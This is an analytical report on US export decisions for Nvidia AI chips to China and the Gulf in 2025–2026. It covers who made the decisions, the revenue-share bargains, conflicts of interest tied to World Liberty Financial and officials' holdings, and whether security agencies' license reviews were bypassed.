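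In May, Huang told investors that American policy was based on the mistaken belief that China could not make its own AI chips. Fortune (2025) noted how carefully he avoided provoking the president while criticizing the policy.

Huang had more success on July 10, when he met Trump in the Oval Office. Two people familiar with the meeting told reporters that Huang argued for making American technology the global standard, that Sacks was there and supported him, and that Trump agreed within about an hour that Nvidia's chips could return to China. Nvidia described the meeting in more general terms, writing that Huang had reaffirmed the company's support for Trump's efforts to create jobs, build domestic AI infrastructure and keep America ahead in AI.

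Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead said that the H20 was part of the trade negotiations with China. It is unclear whether the negotiators promised the chip to China before Huang met Trump. If they had already promised it in June, Huang was asking Trump for something that Trump's own officials had conceded. If they had not, Huang may have persuaded Trump first, and the officials may then have presented the decision as part of the trade deal. It is also possible that the negotiators had agreed in general terms to relax some controls, and that Trump and Huang's meeting settled which ones.

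Bessent's reasons went beyond trade. Fortune (2025) reported that in August he said the United States did not want Huawei to have "a digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's program of building infrastructure in developing countries. Sacks and Lutnick shared his concern that Chinese technology would become the standard, and by the summer at least three senior officials were defending H20 sales in public. The best-known objections came from outside the government, in the former officials' letter to Lutnick.

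### Bargaining over the percentage

The evidence of who made the decision is strongest for the revenue share. Razdan reports in *Trump confirms deal with Nvidia chief* that Trump said he had personally negotiated it with Huang. BIS is unlikely to have proposed it, since some of the bureau's lawyers learned of it from the news.

Huang described a similar negotiation over the H200 when two House committees questioned him on December 1, 2026. He said Trump started at 50% of sales and he himself suggested 15%, the rate they had agreed on for the H20. "And then when he decided 25 percent, I accepted that," he said (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Huang also said Nvidia would comply if the government asked for the same share of Blackwell sales.

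According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways from Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting them, or why Nvidia had stopped selling to it. He also could not recall whether he had deleted text messages he exchanged with Trump and Lutnick. Before the interview, the White House counsel's office sent his lawyers guidance asking him to consider how his answers might affect national security, but it did not try to block his testimony.

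Huang's account of the bargaining is still fairly credible. He gave it under oath, and it resembles what Trump had said about the H20 sixteen months earlier. Both men had some reason to describe the negotiation as they did. Trump likes to present himself as a dealmaker, and it suits Huang if people believe the president demanded the payment and Nvidia didn't offer it. But those motives would affect the details of their accounts more than the basic fact that the two men set the rate between them.

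Trump also appears not to have chosen the 25% rate from options prepared by an agency. He announced it two weeks before Lutnick made his finding in support of the tariff, so the Commerce Department was supplying a legal basis for a figure already public.

### The refusal of Blackwell

Huang did not always get what he asked for, even when Trump was inclined to agree. Trump planned to discuss Huang's request to sell Blackwell chips in China at his October 30, 2025 meeting with Xi Jinping in South Korea, according to The Decoder's *Trump advisers block plan to ease Nvidia chip exports to China*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Unnamed officials told the Journal, whose article Magzter reprinted, that Rubio and others warned Trump the sales would threaten national security by strengthening China's data centers.

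Lutnick and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, also opposed the sales, according to the same officials. Both had helped lead the trade talks, and the United States was already preparing other concessions in exchange for rare earth magnets. They may have seen selling Blackwell chips as an unnecessary concession as well as a security risk. Trump decided not to raise the subject after nearly all his senior advisers opposed the sales.

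Public statements from the trip support part of this account. Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn't Cover Blackwell* (2025) reports that Trump told reporters "We did discuss chips" but said the talks had not covered approving Blackwell sales. On the same flight, Greer said Nvidia would talk to China and see what was possible, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025). If the Journal's sources are right about Greer, he opposed selling the newest chips but not all chip sales.

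The officials who stopped Blackwell sales to China included Lutnick, who had defended sales of the older H20 in July. Their coalition was therefore much less likely to hold together when Nvidia asked to sell the H200, which was also older than Blackwell.

### The choice of the H200

Bloomberg reported on November 21, 2025, three weeks after the meeting with Xi, that officials were in early discussions about the H200 proposal. Three days later Lutnick said on television that Trump would make the final decision and was hearing from "lots of different advisers", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025). Trump announced his approval on December 8, 17 days after the proposal became public.

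The fullest description of the discussions comes from one unnamed person cited in Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025). This person said that officials had considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to selling it everything in order to overwhelm Huawei, and had taken the views of "national security hawks" into account. It is unclear whether Rubio and Greer were among the hawks, or whether they accepted H200 sales in exchange for keeping Blackwell out of China.

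*Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025), which broke the news of the approval, also described it as a compromise. According to people familiar with White House thinking, some officials believed export controls had largely failed. China's refusal to buy the H20 had helped Huawei, so these officials looked for a chip good enough for Beijing to accept.

Sacks supported this approach, but four days after Trump's announcement he said that China was rejecting the chips, and he was already unsure that the plan would work, according to Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). The administration still went ahead with the plan.

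Kessler's known role came mainly after the decision. His bureau wrote the rule and handled the applications. Three people told The Information that he pressed his staff to approve H200 sales quickly (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

### Huang's access to Trump

Huang and Trump met often in 2025. According to Gill, in *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Spoke To Trump*, Lutnick told CNBC that the two men had discussed the H200 more than a dozen times before Trump decided. Several of their known contacts came just before a decision.

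| Contact | What followed |
|---|---|
| Dinner in Florida, early April 2025 | A reported pause, then the H20 license requirement on April 9 |
| Oval Office meeting, July 10 | Nvidia announced on July 14 that the government had promised H20 licenses |
| White House meeting, August 6 | Commerce began issuing the licenses on August 8, with the 15% share agreed |
| Reported appeals over Blackwell, October | Trump did not raise Blackwell with Xi and later refused to sell it |
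| Meeting in Washington, December 3 | Trump announced the H200 approval on December 8 |

*Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025) describes the December meeting. After three of the five contacts, Nvidia got much of what it wanted within five days. The timing alone does not prove that Huang changed Trump's mind, because a president may invite a chief executive because a decision is close. However, Trump himself said that he and Huang had struck the August bargain together.

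Huang testified that his two main contacts in the administration were Trump and Lutnick (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*). "Whenever he calls I'm at his service," he said of the president. Press accounts give Sacks a larger part in the chip decisions than Huang's testimony suggests, but Sacks could have influenced Trump without being one of Huang's main contacts.

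The relationship remained close in late 2026. After Huang resigned on November 12, Trump publicly urged Nvidia's board to bring him back, and when it did so on November 23, he told CNBC that he had "convinced" the directors (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved': Trump says 'I convinced' Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang*). *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed the board had received input from senior government officials.

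### Did Trump decide, or did his advisers?

Trump may have made these decisions himself after talking to company heads. This explanation fits the revenue share almost perfectly and the H20 reversal reasonably well. It also fits the H200 decision, since Lutnick said in advance that the choice would be Trump's and Huang had many chances to make his case. But if talking to Huang had been enough, Nvidia would have kept selling the H20 in April and won permission to sell Blackwell chips in October. Trump seems to have sided with Huang when his advisers were divided or in favor, and against him when nearly all of them objected.

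Another explanation is that a few advisers made the decisions and Trump approved them. The UAE agreement is the best example, because a president has little time during a state visit to work out the terms of a chip deal. Sacks was central to the talks, according to press accounts. The end of the diffusion rule may be another example. The theory works less well for China, where Trump himself negotiated percentages with a chief executive. An adviser who only needed his signature would not have left that to him. The advisers also disagreed with each other. Lutnick defended H20 sales alongside Sacks and Bessent in July but reportedly joined Rubio in opposing Blackwell sales three months later.

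The agencies may also have prepared options for Trump to choose among, as the NSC process is meant to work. In support of this, Bloomberg's source described a range of options for the H200, and Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reports weeks of deliberation with advisers. The H20 ban may have followed a similar course, since officials had planned restrictions before Commerce acted in the president's name. However, Bloomberg's source spoke of "administration officials" considering the options, which could mean a few people in the White House or a full study by the departments. BIS did not publish the limits on quantity, testing and customers until five weeks after Trump announced the sales, though the departments may have discussed them before the announcement.

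All three explanations assume that Trump's decisions were final, but they were not always. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Trump had approved new chip curbs aimed at China three times, and that Lutnick had stalled them even after a confrontation in the Oval Office. The report's sources were unnamed, and Lutnick may have had practical objections to the text of the curbs. But eight days after the report, Commerce published its remote-access rule and credited it to the Treasury Department and the NSC, which would be consistent with other officials having lost patience with Lutnick's department.

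## Did officials or their families stand to gain?

The Trump and Witkoff families made money from Emirati investors while the administration was deciding how many chips the UAE could buy. In January 2025, associates of Sheikh Tahnoon, the Emirati official seeking the chips, agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the families' cryptocurrency company. In May, an investment firm that Tahnoon chairs chose the company's digital currency for a $2 billion purchase. Trump also owned Nvidia shares when he approved chip sales to China. The White House and World Liberty deny that these interests affected policy, and no public evidence shows that anyone exchanged chips for money.

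### The $500 million stake

Trump, his Middle East envoy Steve Witkoff and their sons launched World Liberty shortly before the 2024 election. On January 16, 2025, four days before Trump took office, two of Tahnoon's associates signed the contract for the 49% stake in the company. *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* (Weiss, 2026) reports that both men hold top positions at G42, the Emirati company that wanted the chips.

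The public learned of the sale a year later, when the Wall Street Journal reported it and World Liberty confirmed it. When Fortune asked Eric Trump, the president's son, in May 2025 whether G42 had invested in the company, he declined to name the investors.

The families stood to gain whether or not World Liberty made a profit. According to Bloomberg News (2026), citing the Journal, the first installment was $250 million, of which $187 million went to Trump family entities. At least $31 million was due to entities linked to the Witkoffs, and another $31 million went to one linked to the other two founders. These sums total at least $249 million, so the company itself kept very little of the first payment.

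World Liberty told Fortune that any claim of a link between the investment and the chip decisions was "100% false". The White House said there are no conflicts of interest because Trump's children manage his assets in a trust. The trust keeps Trump from running the business, but he still benefits financially.

The partnership has since grown. In August 2026, Tahnoon and his co-investors held 49% of a holding company that World Liberty had created to obtain a bank charter, according to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026). A federal banking regulator had given the planned bank preliminary approval a few weeks earlier.

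### The $2 billion stablecoin deal

World Liberty announced a stablecoin called USD1 on March 25, 2025. A stablecoin is a digital token designed to keep a fixed value, in this case one dollar. In early May, Steve Witkoff's son Zach, a co-founder of World Liberty, said that the Emirati investment firm MGX would use USD1 to buy a $2 billion stake in Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. The deal worked in three steps:

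1. MGX gave World Liberty $2 billion and received 2 billion USD1 tokens.
2. MGX gave the tokens to Binance in return for the stake.
3. World Liberty invested the dollars and earned interest on them for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation.

World Liberty could not keep the $2 billion, because it has to return the dollars when someone redeems the tokens. Its profit comes from the interest. At a rate of 4%, this would be:

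$2 billion × 4% = $80 million a year, before costs

If MGX had paid Binance in ordinary dollars, World Liberty would have earned nothing from the payment. MGX said it had compared several stablecoins on their business suitability, the assets behind them and their compliance history. USD1 was only about five weeks old, so it had little compliance history. Tahnoon's side may also have had a commercial reason to choose USD1, since his associates had already agreed to buy almost half of the company that issued it.

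The families' exact share of the interest is unclear. In April 2025, World Liberty's website listed a Trump entity as owning 60% of the company, which is hard to reconcile with the sale of 49% to the Emirati investors in January. The website may have been out of date, or the sale may not have closed yet. The Trump entity was also entitled to 75% of certain revenue from sales of WLFI, a separate World Liberty token.

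### How the dates overlap

| Date | Chip decisions | World Liberty |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | | Tahnoon's associates agree to buy 49%, and a G42 executive becomes an adviser |
| March 2025 | Tahnoon asks for chips in Washington and dines with Trump | The company announces USD1 days later |
| Early May 2025 | A new proposal raises the UAE's allowance from about 100,000 chips a year to 500,000 | Zach Witkoff announces the MGX deal |
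| May 15, 2025 | Trump presents the agreement in Abu Dhabi | |
| November 2025 | Commerce authorizes up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 | |
| Early 2026 | | The Journal reveals the 49% stake |
| July 2026 | The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempts G42 from chip licenses until April 2027 | |
| August 2026 | | Tahnoon's group holds 49% of the planned bank's holding company |

The most striking overlap is in early May 2025, when the proposed number of chips increased fivefold around the time of the MGX announcement. But the UAE had been asking for chips since the Biden administration, and Trump's trip gave both governments a deadline unrelated to World Liberty.

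### The New York Times investigation

The New York Times published the most detailed account of the overlap on September 15, 2025, after interviewing more than 75 people. The reporters found "no evidence that one deal was explicitly offered in return for the other", but argued that the combination was still extraordinary and had blurred the line between government and personal business. The article was part of a prize-winning series, and the Pulitzer Prizes website reproduces it.

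The investigation found several connections between the two deals. Fiacc Larkin, a G42 executive, also worked for World Liberty as an adviser during the chip talks. Witkoff reportedly argued for giving the UAE access to chips while his family's company was arranging the MGX deal. In text messages that the Times reviewed, another G42 executive described an effort to get Witkoff's help with the Commerce Department, which was moving cautiously.

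The White House disputed the account of the text messages and said that officials had briefed Witkoff on the chip talks but that he "did not participate". Federal ethics rules restrict taking part in a decision but not being briefed on it. But two people told the Times that Witkoff had urged senior White House officials to complete the deal before Trump's trip.

World Liberty said in May that Witkoff was fully divesting from the company. A disclosure form showed that he still had a financial interest in August, and the White House said he was still selling. UAE investors had also put money into a New York hotel project of his in 2013 and 2019.

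The White House called the MGX transaction "totally unrelated to any government business", and World Liberty also denied any connection. More than four months before the 49% stake became public, the Times said there was no evidence of an explicit exchange. Later reports show that the families had a larger financial interest than the Times knew about, but do not show an explicit exchange.

### What the conflict-of-interest law requires

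Section 208 of the criminal code, the main federal conflict-of-interest law, forbids executive branch employees to participate "personally and substantially" in a particular government matter that will affect their own financial interests, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *18 U.S.C. § 208* (1994). The law also covers the interests of the employee's spouse, minor child or business partner, and of an organization the employee serves, as PolicyRisk's *§208 Acts affecting a personal financial interest* explains.

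The law is hard to apply to Steve Witkoff. Zach Witkoff is an adult, so section 208 does not treat his interests as his father's. Steve Witkoff's own remaining interest in World Liberty counts, but prosecutors would have to show that the chip decision directly affected its value. A license for G42 does not obviously make a cryptocurrency company more valuable unless the two deals were linked. Separate, noncriminal ethics rules can require officials to stay out of matters involving their relatives' interests.

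Section 208 also covers "special government employees", who may work for the government for up to 130 days in any 365-day period. David Sacks, then the White House AI and cryptocurrency adviser, had this status and remained a partner at Craft Ventures, his investment firm. An official who fully discloses a conflict can get a written waiver in advance if the interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect the integrity of their work.

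### Sacks's waivers

Sacks received two waivers from the White House counsel, David Warrington.

| Waiver | What it allowed | Holdings at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency, March 5, 2025 | Work on policies affecting the digital asset industry as a whole | Private stakes in digital asset companies, under 3.8% of Sacks's investments |
| AI, March 31, 2025 | Work on decisions that could affect his AI investments | AI investments under 2% of Sacks's holdings and under 1% of Craft's |

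Before the first waiver, Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency and related investments, of which at least $85 million was Sacks's own. *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reports that they had owned Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana. Sacks also sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI. When Warrington signed the AI waiver, Sacks and Craft were selling almost all their remaining stakes in AI companies, and Warrington expected them to finish by the end of June. The UAE agreement came in May. A Craft spokeswoman said Sacks had completed the sales but would not say when.

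The percentages do not show how much money was involved. For someone with $1 billion in investments, 2% would be $20 million. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) that nobody outside the government could check the figures, because Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public.

The size of Sacks's AI holdings also depends on which companies count as AI companies. The Times later found that he and Craft still had 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI, according to Gizmodo. Many software companies use AI, so this count is broader than one limited to AI developers. Few of those software companies would gain directly from chip sales to Abu Dhabi.

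Another possible conflict involved Craft's own investors, which included the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, which Tahnoon now oversees, and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. Craft said the Emirati money was a "tiny percentage" of its funds. The figures in the waiver measure what Sacks and Craft owned, not any interest Sacks might have in keeping good relations with people who could invest in his firm again.

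Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in investments and that government service had cost him a lot of money. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. According to the cryptocurrency waiver, the White House consulted the office but made the decision itself.

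The sales weaken the claim that Sacks supported the UAE deal to enrich himself, and many technology executives shared his views on chip exports. His ties to Gulf investors were still a good reason to have someone else lead the talks.

### Trump's Nvidia shares

Trump's disclosures give the value of each holding and trade as a range, so outside reviewers can only estimate how much Nvidia stock he owned.

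| Date | Estimated holding | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $615,000 to $1.3 million | Washington Post |
| End of 2025 | At least $12 million | ABC News |
| End of August 2026 | $13 million to $62 million | Washington Post |
| November 2026 | $11 million to $55 million | Reuters |

The Post's August figure comes from EconoTimes' *Disclosure Review Suggests Trump Held Up to $62 Million in Nvidia Stock* (2026), and Reuters' estimate comes from a report carried by Devdiscourse. Trump's Nvidia holding grew at least ninefold during 2025, the year he approved sales of the H20 and the H200. Nvidia's share price rose by only about 40%, so most of the increase must have come from buying more shares.

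The trade that has drawn the most attention took place on January 6, 2026, when Trump's accounts bought up to $1 million of Nvidia stock and up to $100,000 of AMD stock. A week later, BIS announced its rule on the H200 and AMD's MI325X. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), Warren and Representative Robert Garcia also point to February 10, when the accounts bought at least $1 million of Nvidia stock and Vice President JD Vance announced approval for the sale of another 41,000 Nvidia chips to a project in Armenia.

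The timing is weak evidence of insider trading. Trump had announced the H200 policy on December 8, so investors already knew the most important part of the January news. His accounts made 3,642 trades in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly 60 a day, according to Fortune (2026), so some would precede good news by chance. On February 10 the accounts also bought Boeing, Dell and Motorola Solutions and sold up to $25 million of Meta, which looks more like a reshuffling of the portfolio than a bet on Nvidia.

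The White House says that Trump and his family have no influence over the trades. In ABC News' *Trump owned at least $12 million in Nvidia stock* (2026), a spokesman said that outside financial institutions manage the accounts using computer models that replicate indexes such as the Schwab 1000, which covers about 1,000 large American companies. Nvidia is one of the largest companies in such indexes, so replicating an index could explain much of the holding. It explains other trades less well, such as the purchase of $1 million to $5 million of Axon, the maker of Tasers, on February 10, because Axon is a very small part of the American stock market.

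The disclosures also label some trades "unsolicited", a term brokers normally use when the customer proposes a trade. The label appears on several purchases of bank and technology stocks, but not on the two Nvidia purchases. Warren and Garcia asked Trump to explain the label.

Trump could have a conflict of interest even if he never chose a trade, according to Richard Painter, the chief White House ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush. Painter told Mollman (2026), in *Trump Discloses Hundreds of Stock Trades, Including Nvidia, SpaceX*, that outside managers may ease concerns about insider trading, but a president can still pursue policies that raise the value of stocks he owns. In a true blind trust, Trump would not know what he owned, but he signs disclosures that list the individual trades.

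The H200 decision probably earned Trump little through his shares. Licensed sales to China made up only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue in their best quarter. If the policy had raised Nvidia's value by 2%, a $12 million holding would have gained $240,000. Trump had far more at stake when he urged Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang in November 2026. The shares rose 31.5% on the day Huang returned, which Reuters calculated could have added as much as $17 million to Trump's wealth.

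### Why the law does not bind a president

Section 208 originally did not specify whether it covered the president. The Justice Department concluded in 1974 that it did not, partly because disqualifying a president from a decision could interfere with his constitutional duties. Unlike a cabinet secretary, who can hand a matter to a deputy, a president has no equivalent substitute. Congress later excluded the president and vice president from the law's definition of an employee, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

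Under longstanding government guidance, presidents should behave as if conflict-of-interest law applied to them, but no one can enforce this. The STOCK Act of 2012 requires presidents to disclose their trades and confirms that the ban on insider trading applies to them, but it does not forbid them to own individual stocks.

The Constitution also bars federal officeholders from accepting payments from foreign governments without Congress's consent. Courts have never settled whether this covers a president's ordinary business dealings. The Supreme Court ended lawsuits on the question in 2021, after Trump had left office.

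### Coincidence, favorable treatment or a bribe?

| Explanation | What would support it | Public evidence on the UAE deal |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | Signs that officials would have made the same decisions without the investments | Policy reasons, similar terms for Saudi Arabia, long delays for G42 |
| Favorable treatment | Signs that business ties improved the terms or speeded up the deal | Overlapping interests, Witkoff's reported advocacy, staff objections |
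| Bribe | An offer or acceptance of money in return for an official decision | None |

Under federal law, a payment to an official's relatives or family company can be a bribe, but prosecutors must prove that someone gave or accepted the money in exchange for an official act. Proving this usually takes a message, a witness or a payment that depended on the decision. A case against Trump would be especially difficult because in *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity for official acts and limited the evidence about those acts that prosecutors can use.

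Officials may favor a business partner without any agreement or request, and the partner may invest in the hope that they will. The best test is to compare the UAE with a similar country. In November 2025, Commerce gave G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain the same chip limit, although no Saudi investment in World Liberty is publicly known. G42 had also waited six months for far fewer chips than the May draft would have given it, so if Tahnoon was trying to buy quick approval, he did not get it.

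The comparison has limits, because a Saudi developer has its own property deals with the Trump Organization and because the UAE later got better terms than Saudi Arabia when BIS exempted G42 from licensing. BIS attributed the exemption partly to the UAE's help in the Iran war.

The public evidence establishes a serious conflict of interest. It makes favorable treatment plausible but does not prove it, and it does not establish bribery. Internal records of the May 2025 talks would be more useful than further details of the investments, because they could show why the proposed number of chips rose and who answered the staff's objections.

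### The inquiries so far

Most of the known inquiries are letters from Democratic lawmakers. In May 2025, Senator Warren asked the Office of Government Ethics whether it had supported Sacks's cryptocurrency waiver. In September, according to her office (2025), she and other lawmakers asked Sacks how many days he had worked because they suspected he had exceeded the 130-day limit. Sacks has since left the post and co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). Other members of Congress asked the State Department's internal watchdog to examine Witkoff's and Sacks's roles in the UAE deal.

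Warren and Garcia sent their questions about Trump's trades on August 12, 2026, and asked for answers by August 28. They wanted to know who managed the accounts, whether Trump had directed the Nvidia purchases, and when he learned of the coming H200 announcement. Warren also urged Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to support an investigation.

The Office of Government Ethics reviews disclosures but cannot prosecute anyone. According to JURIST's *Trump disclosure reveals repeated lapses under ethics laws*, enforcement is up to the Justice Department, whose leaders Trump appoints. IBTimes UK's *Trump Bought Nvidia Stock* reported in May 2026 that no one had announced a formal investigation of the trades.

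## Did the security agencies review the sales, or were they bypassed?

Other agencies helped the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) review Nvidia's H200 sales to China, although Trump had already announced that the sales would go ahead. The Information reported in November 2026 that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 exports quickly, sometimes against the wishes of other departments. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has testified that Chinese companies edited draft security conditions for the sales, and that he presented their position to US agencies. BIS says it examines every application for security risks, and by May 2026 it had approved only about a quarter of the chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. Much less evidence has emerged about how the agencies reviewed the H20 and Gulf sales.

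### What "sidelined" can mean

Critics who say that the administration sidelined its security agencies may be making any of three charges:

- BIS issued licenses without letting the State, Defense and Energy departments examine the applications.
- The departments examined the applications, but only after the president had announced that the sales would happen.
- The departments objected and BIS overruled them, or senior officials hurried the staff who were doing the review.

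Skipping the security agencies' review would normally violate the licensing procedure. The president may lawfully announce the result before the review, but that makes it much harder for departments to object. Overruling a department can also be lawful, as long as the department can appeal.

| Licenses | Review skipped? | Political decision first? | Objections overruled or staff hurried? |
|---|---|---|---|
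| Gulf, late 2025 | No public evidence | Yes, in May 2025 | Objections reported before the agreement, none known during licensing |
| H20, from August 2025 | No public evidence | Yes, in July 2025, according to Nvidia | No known objections from reviewers, but quick approval after Huang met Trump |
| H200, 2026 | No, other agencies took part | Yes, in December 2025 | Yes, according to unnamed sources |

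### The Gulf licenses

Trump presented the agreement with the UAE in May 2025, and news of the first licenses came about five months later. Unless the companies applied late, the departments had more than the 90 days that the regulations normally allow. Press reports attributed the wait to bargaining over Emirati investment, so it is poor evidence of a careful security review.

The known objections came earlier, from National Security Council staff and Pentagon officials, and concerned the agreement itself. Once Trump had announced the campus with the UAE's president beside him, an official reviewing a license could still propose conditions, but refusing it would have undone a presidential commitment.

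Commerce announced the November 2025 limits for G42 and Humain before it had settled the security requirements. The first chips reached the UAE about six months later. The order matters less if BIS held back deliveries until the terms were final.

The July 2026 exemption went further than any of these licenses, because G42 and the other listed buyers can import chips without a license application that the Pentagon could object to. BIS made this change in a published rule. It is unclear whether the Pentagon supported it.

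### The H20 licenses

On August 8, 2025, BIS began issuing H20 licenses, 25 days after Nvidia said that it was filing applications and that the government had assured it of approval. The regulations allow 39 days for referring an application and hearing from the departments. A department can answer early, so the speed doesn't prove that anyone cut the review short.

Reuters reported on August 1 that BIS had not yet issued any of the promised licenses. It began issuing them a week later, two days after Jensen Huang met Trump and agreed to the 15% revenue share. The departments may well have finished their reviews by then, but the timing suggests that the licenses were held up until Huang agreed to share revenue.

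Some BIS employees learned of that bargain from the news, which means the White House kept them out of the financial terms, but not necessarily out of the security review. The licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 cover the H200 and AMD's MI325X, so they cannot show whether any department opposed the H20.

### The H200 review after the announcement

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) describes the January rule on the H200 as one that "follows" Trump's announcement of December 8. Advisers had discussed the options with Trump before he decided, but the departments could not examine actual applications under the new policy until after he announced the decision to sell.

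That left them with smaller questions, such as which companies could buy the chips, how many each could have and on what conditions. These still matter, because a license for a civilian carmaker carries different risks from one for a military supplier. But an official who believed China should not have any H200s had little left to argue for.

The review then took months. The Financial Times reported in early February 2026 that the sales were waiting for a national security review in which the State Department wanted tougher restrictions. On February 24, David Peters, who heads export enforcement at Commerce, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had still not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that by mid-May Commerce had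 cleared about 10 Chinese companies, with licenses for up to 75,000 chips each.

An agency that approved whatever the president had announced without reviewing it could have moved faster. But part of the delay may have come from working out conditions that Nvidia's customers would accept.

Nvidia says the process "spanned more than half a year" (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*). That is too long for the approvals in the House records, because BIS had approved nearly 880,000 chips by May 11, 154 days after Trump's announcement. The statement makes more sense as a description of the whole program, since Reuters was still reporting newly approved buyers in August.

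### The report that Kessler overrode objections

The most direct allegation against BIS concerns Kessler. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that he had pressured staff "in recent months" to speed up H200 approvals, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two of them said he had in some cases told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. The Next Web, which published Stanciuc's article, had not independently verified The Information's report.

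Three sources reasonably support the claim that staff were pressed to work faster, but that is the less damaging claim. The law sets deadlines, and Nvidia had been waiting since December for sales that the president had publicly approved, so the head of a licensing agency could ask for quicker decisions without wanting worse ones.

The claim about objections is more serious, but it has only two sources. What they describe may have followed the rules, because Commerce's appointee decides disputes at the lowest level of review. If Kessler steered those decisions and no department appealed, he used an advantage that the procedure gives Commerce, but he broke the procedure if he had staff issue licenses before the departments could respond or appeal.

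It also matters whether the objections were formal recommendations to deny a license, because an official can voice doubts on a call without asking for a denial.

The House records cannot resolve any of this because they end on May 11, and "recent months" in an article published in November probably refers to the summer and fall. BIS seems to have kept approving applications after May. The records show 4,000 chips for the carmaker BYD, but people familiar with the approvals later told The New York Times that BYD could buy tens of thousands. They also said that roughly two dozen Chinese firms had permission to buy or handle H200s. The higher count of firms could partly come from including companies that only handle the chips.

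BIS told CNBC that its decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies", according to Inquisitr. This addresses the charge that BIS acted alone, but not the claim by The Information's sources that BIS heard the objections and approved the sales anyway.

### Nvidia's lawyer on the interagency call

Four lawmakers questioned Teter under oath for nine and a half hours on December 2, 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) summarizes his account of how the H200 conditions took shape:

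1. Around early 2026, Kessler sent Teter proposed national security conditions for the sales.
2. To assist Kessler, Teter shared them with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu.
3. The companies sent back edits, which Teter combined into a single position.
4. At Kessler's request, Teter joined a call among US government agencies and presented the Chinese companies' position.

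This testimony is some of the best evidence that other agencies took part in the review. It also shows that Kessler, who was running the process, brought the seller into it to speak for the buyers.

It makes sense to ask buyers about conditions, because the exporter has to pass the conditions on to them and a condition that no customer can meet amounts to a ban. A cloud company may also know better than a licensing officer how it could screen remote users. But buyers have an interest in weaker conditions, particularly on matters that BIS cannot easily check inside China. The agencies would have needed to compare each edit with the original draft and ask what protection they were giving up.

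The committee says in its heading that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions. The summary supports a narrower claim, that Chinese companies proposed changes and US agencies heard them. It does not identify any edit that BIS accepted. The Pentagon listed some approved buyers as military companies only after BIS had licensed them, so that label may also be premature for some of the companies.

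Teter's account is fairly credible because he was speaking under oath about his own actions, which do not make Nvidia look good. But the published version is the Republican majority's paraphrase, and the two Republican chairmen who attended disagreed about how well he answered questions. Brian Mast of the Foreign Affairs Committee said that Teter "knew all the answers", according to a Reuters story carried by ChinaTechNews, *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026). John Moolenaar complained in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) that Teter could not give "straight answers" about Nvidia's compliance with export controls.

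Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, also attended, and his remarks reported by Reuters focused on Nvidia's own controls. Meeks recalled that Huang had said Teter was in charge of export compliance, while Teter said "it really wasn't him". If nobody at Nvidia clearly held that job, BIS had less reason to rely on what the company certified about its customers.

Nvidia responded to the interview by pointing to new measures to strengthen its national security safeguards. BIS had defended its licensing two weeks earlier, before Teter's account of the call became public.

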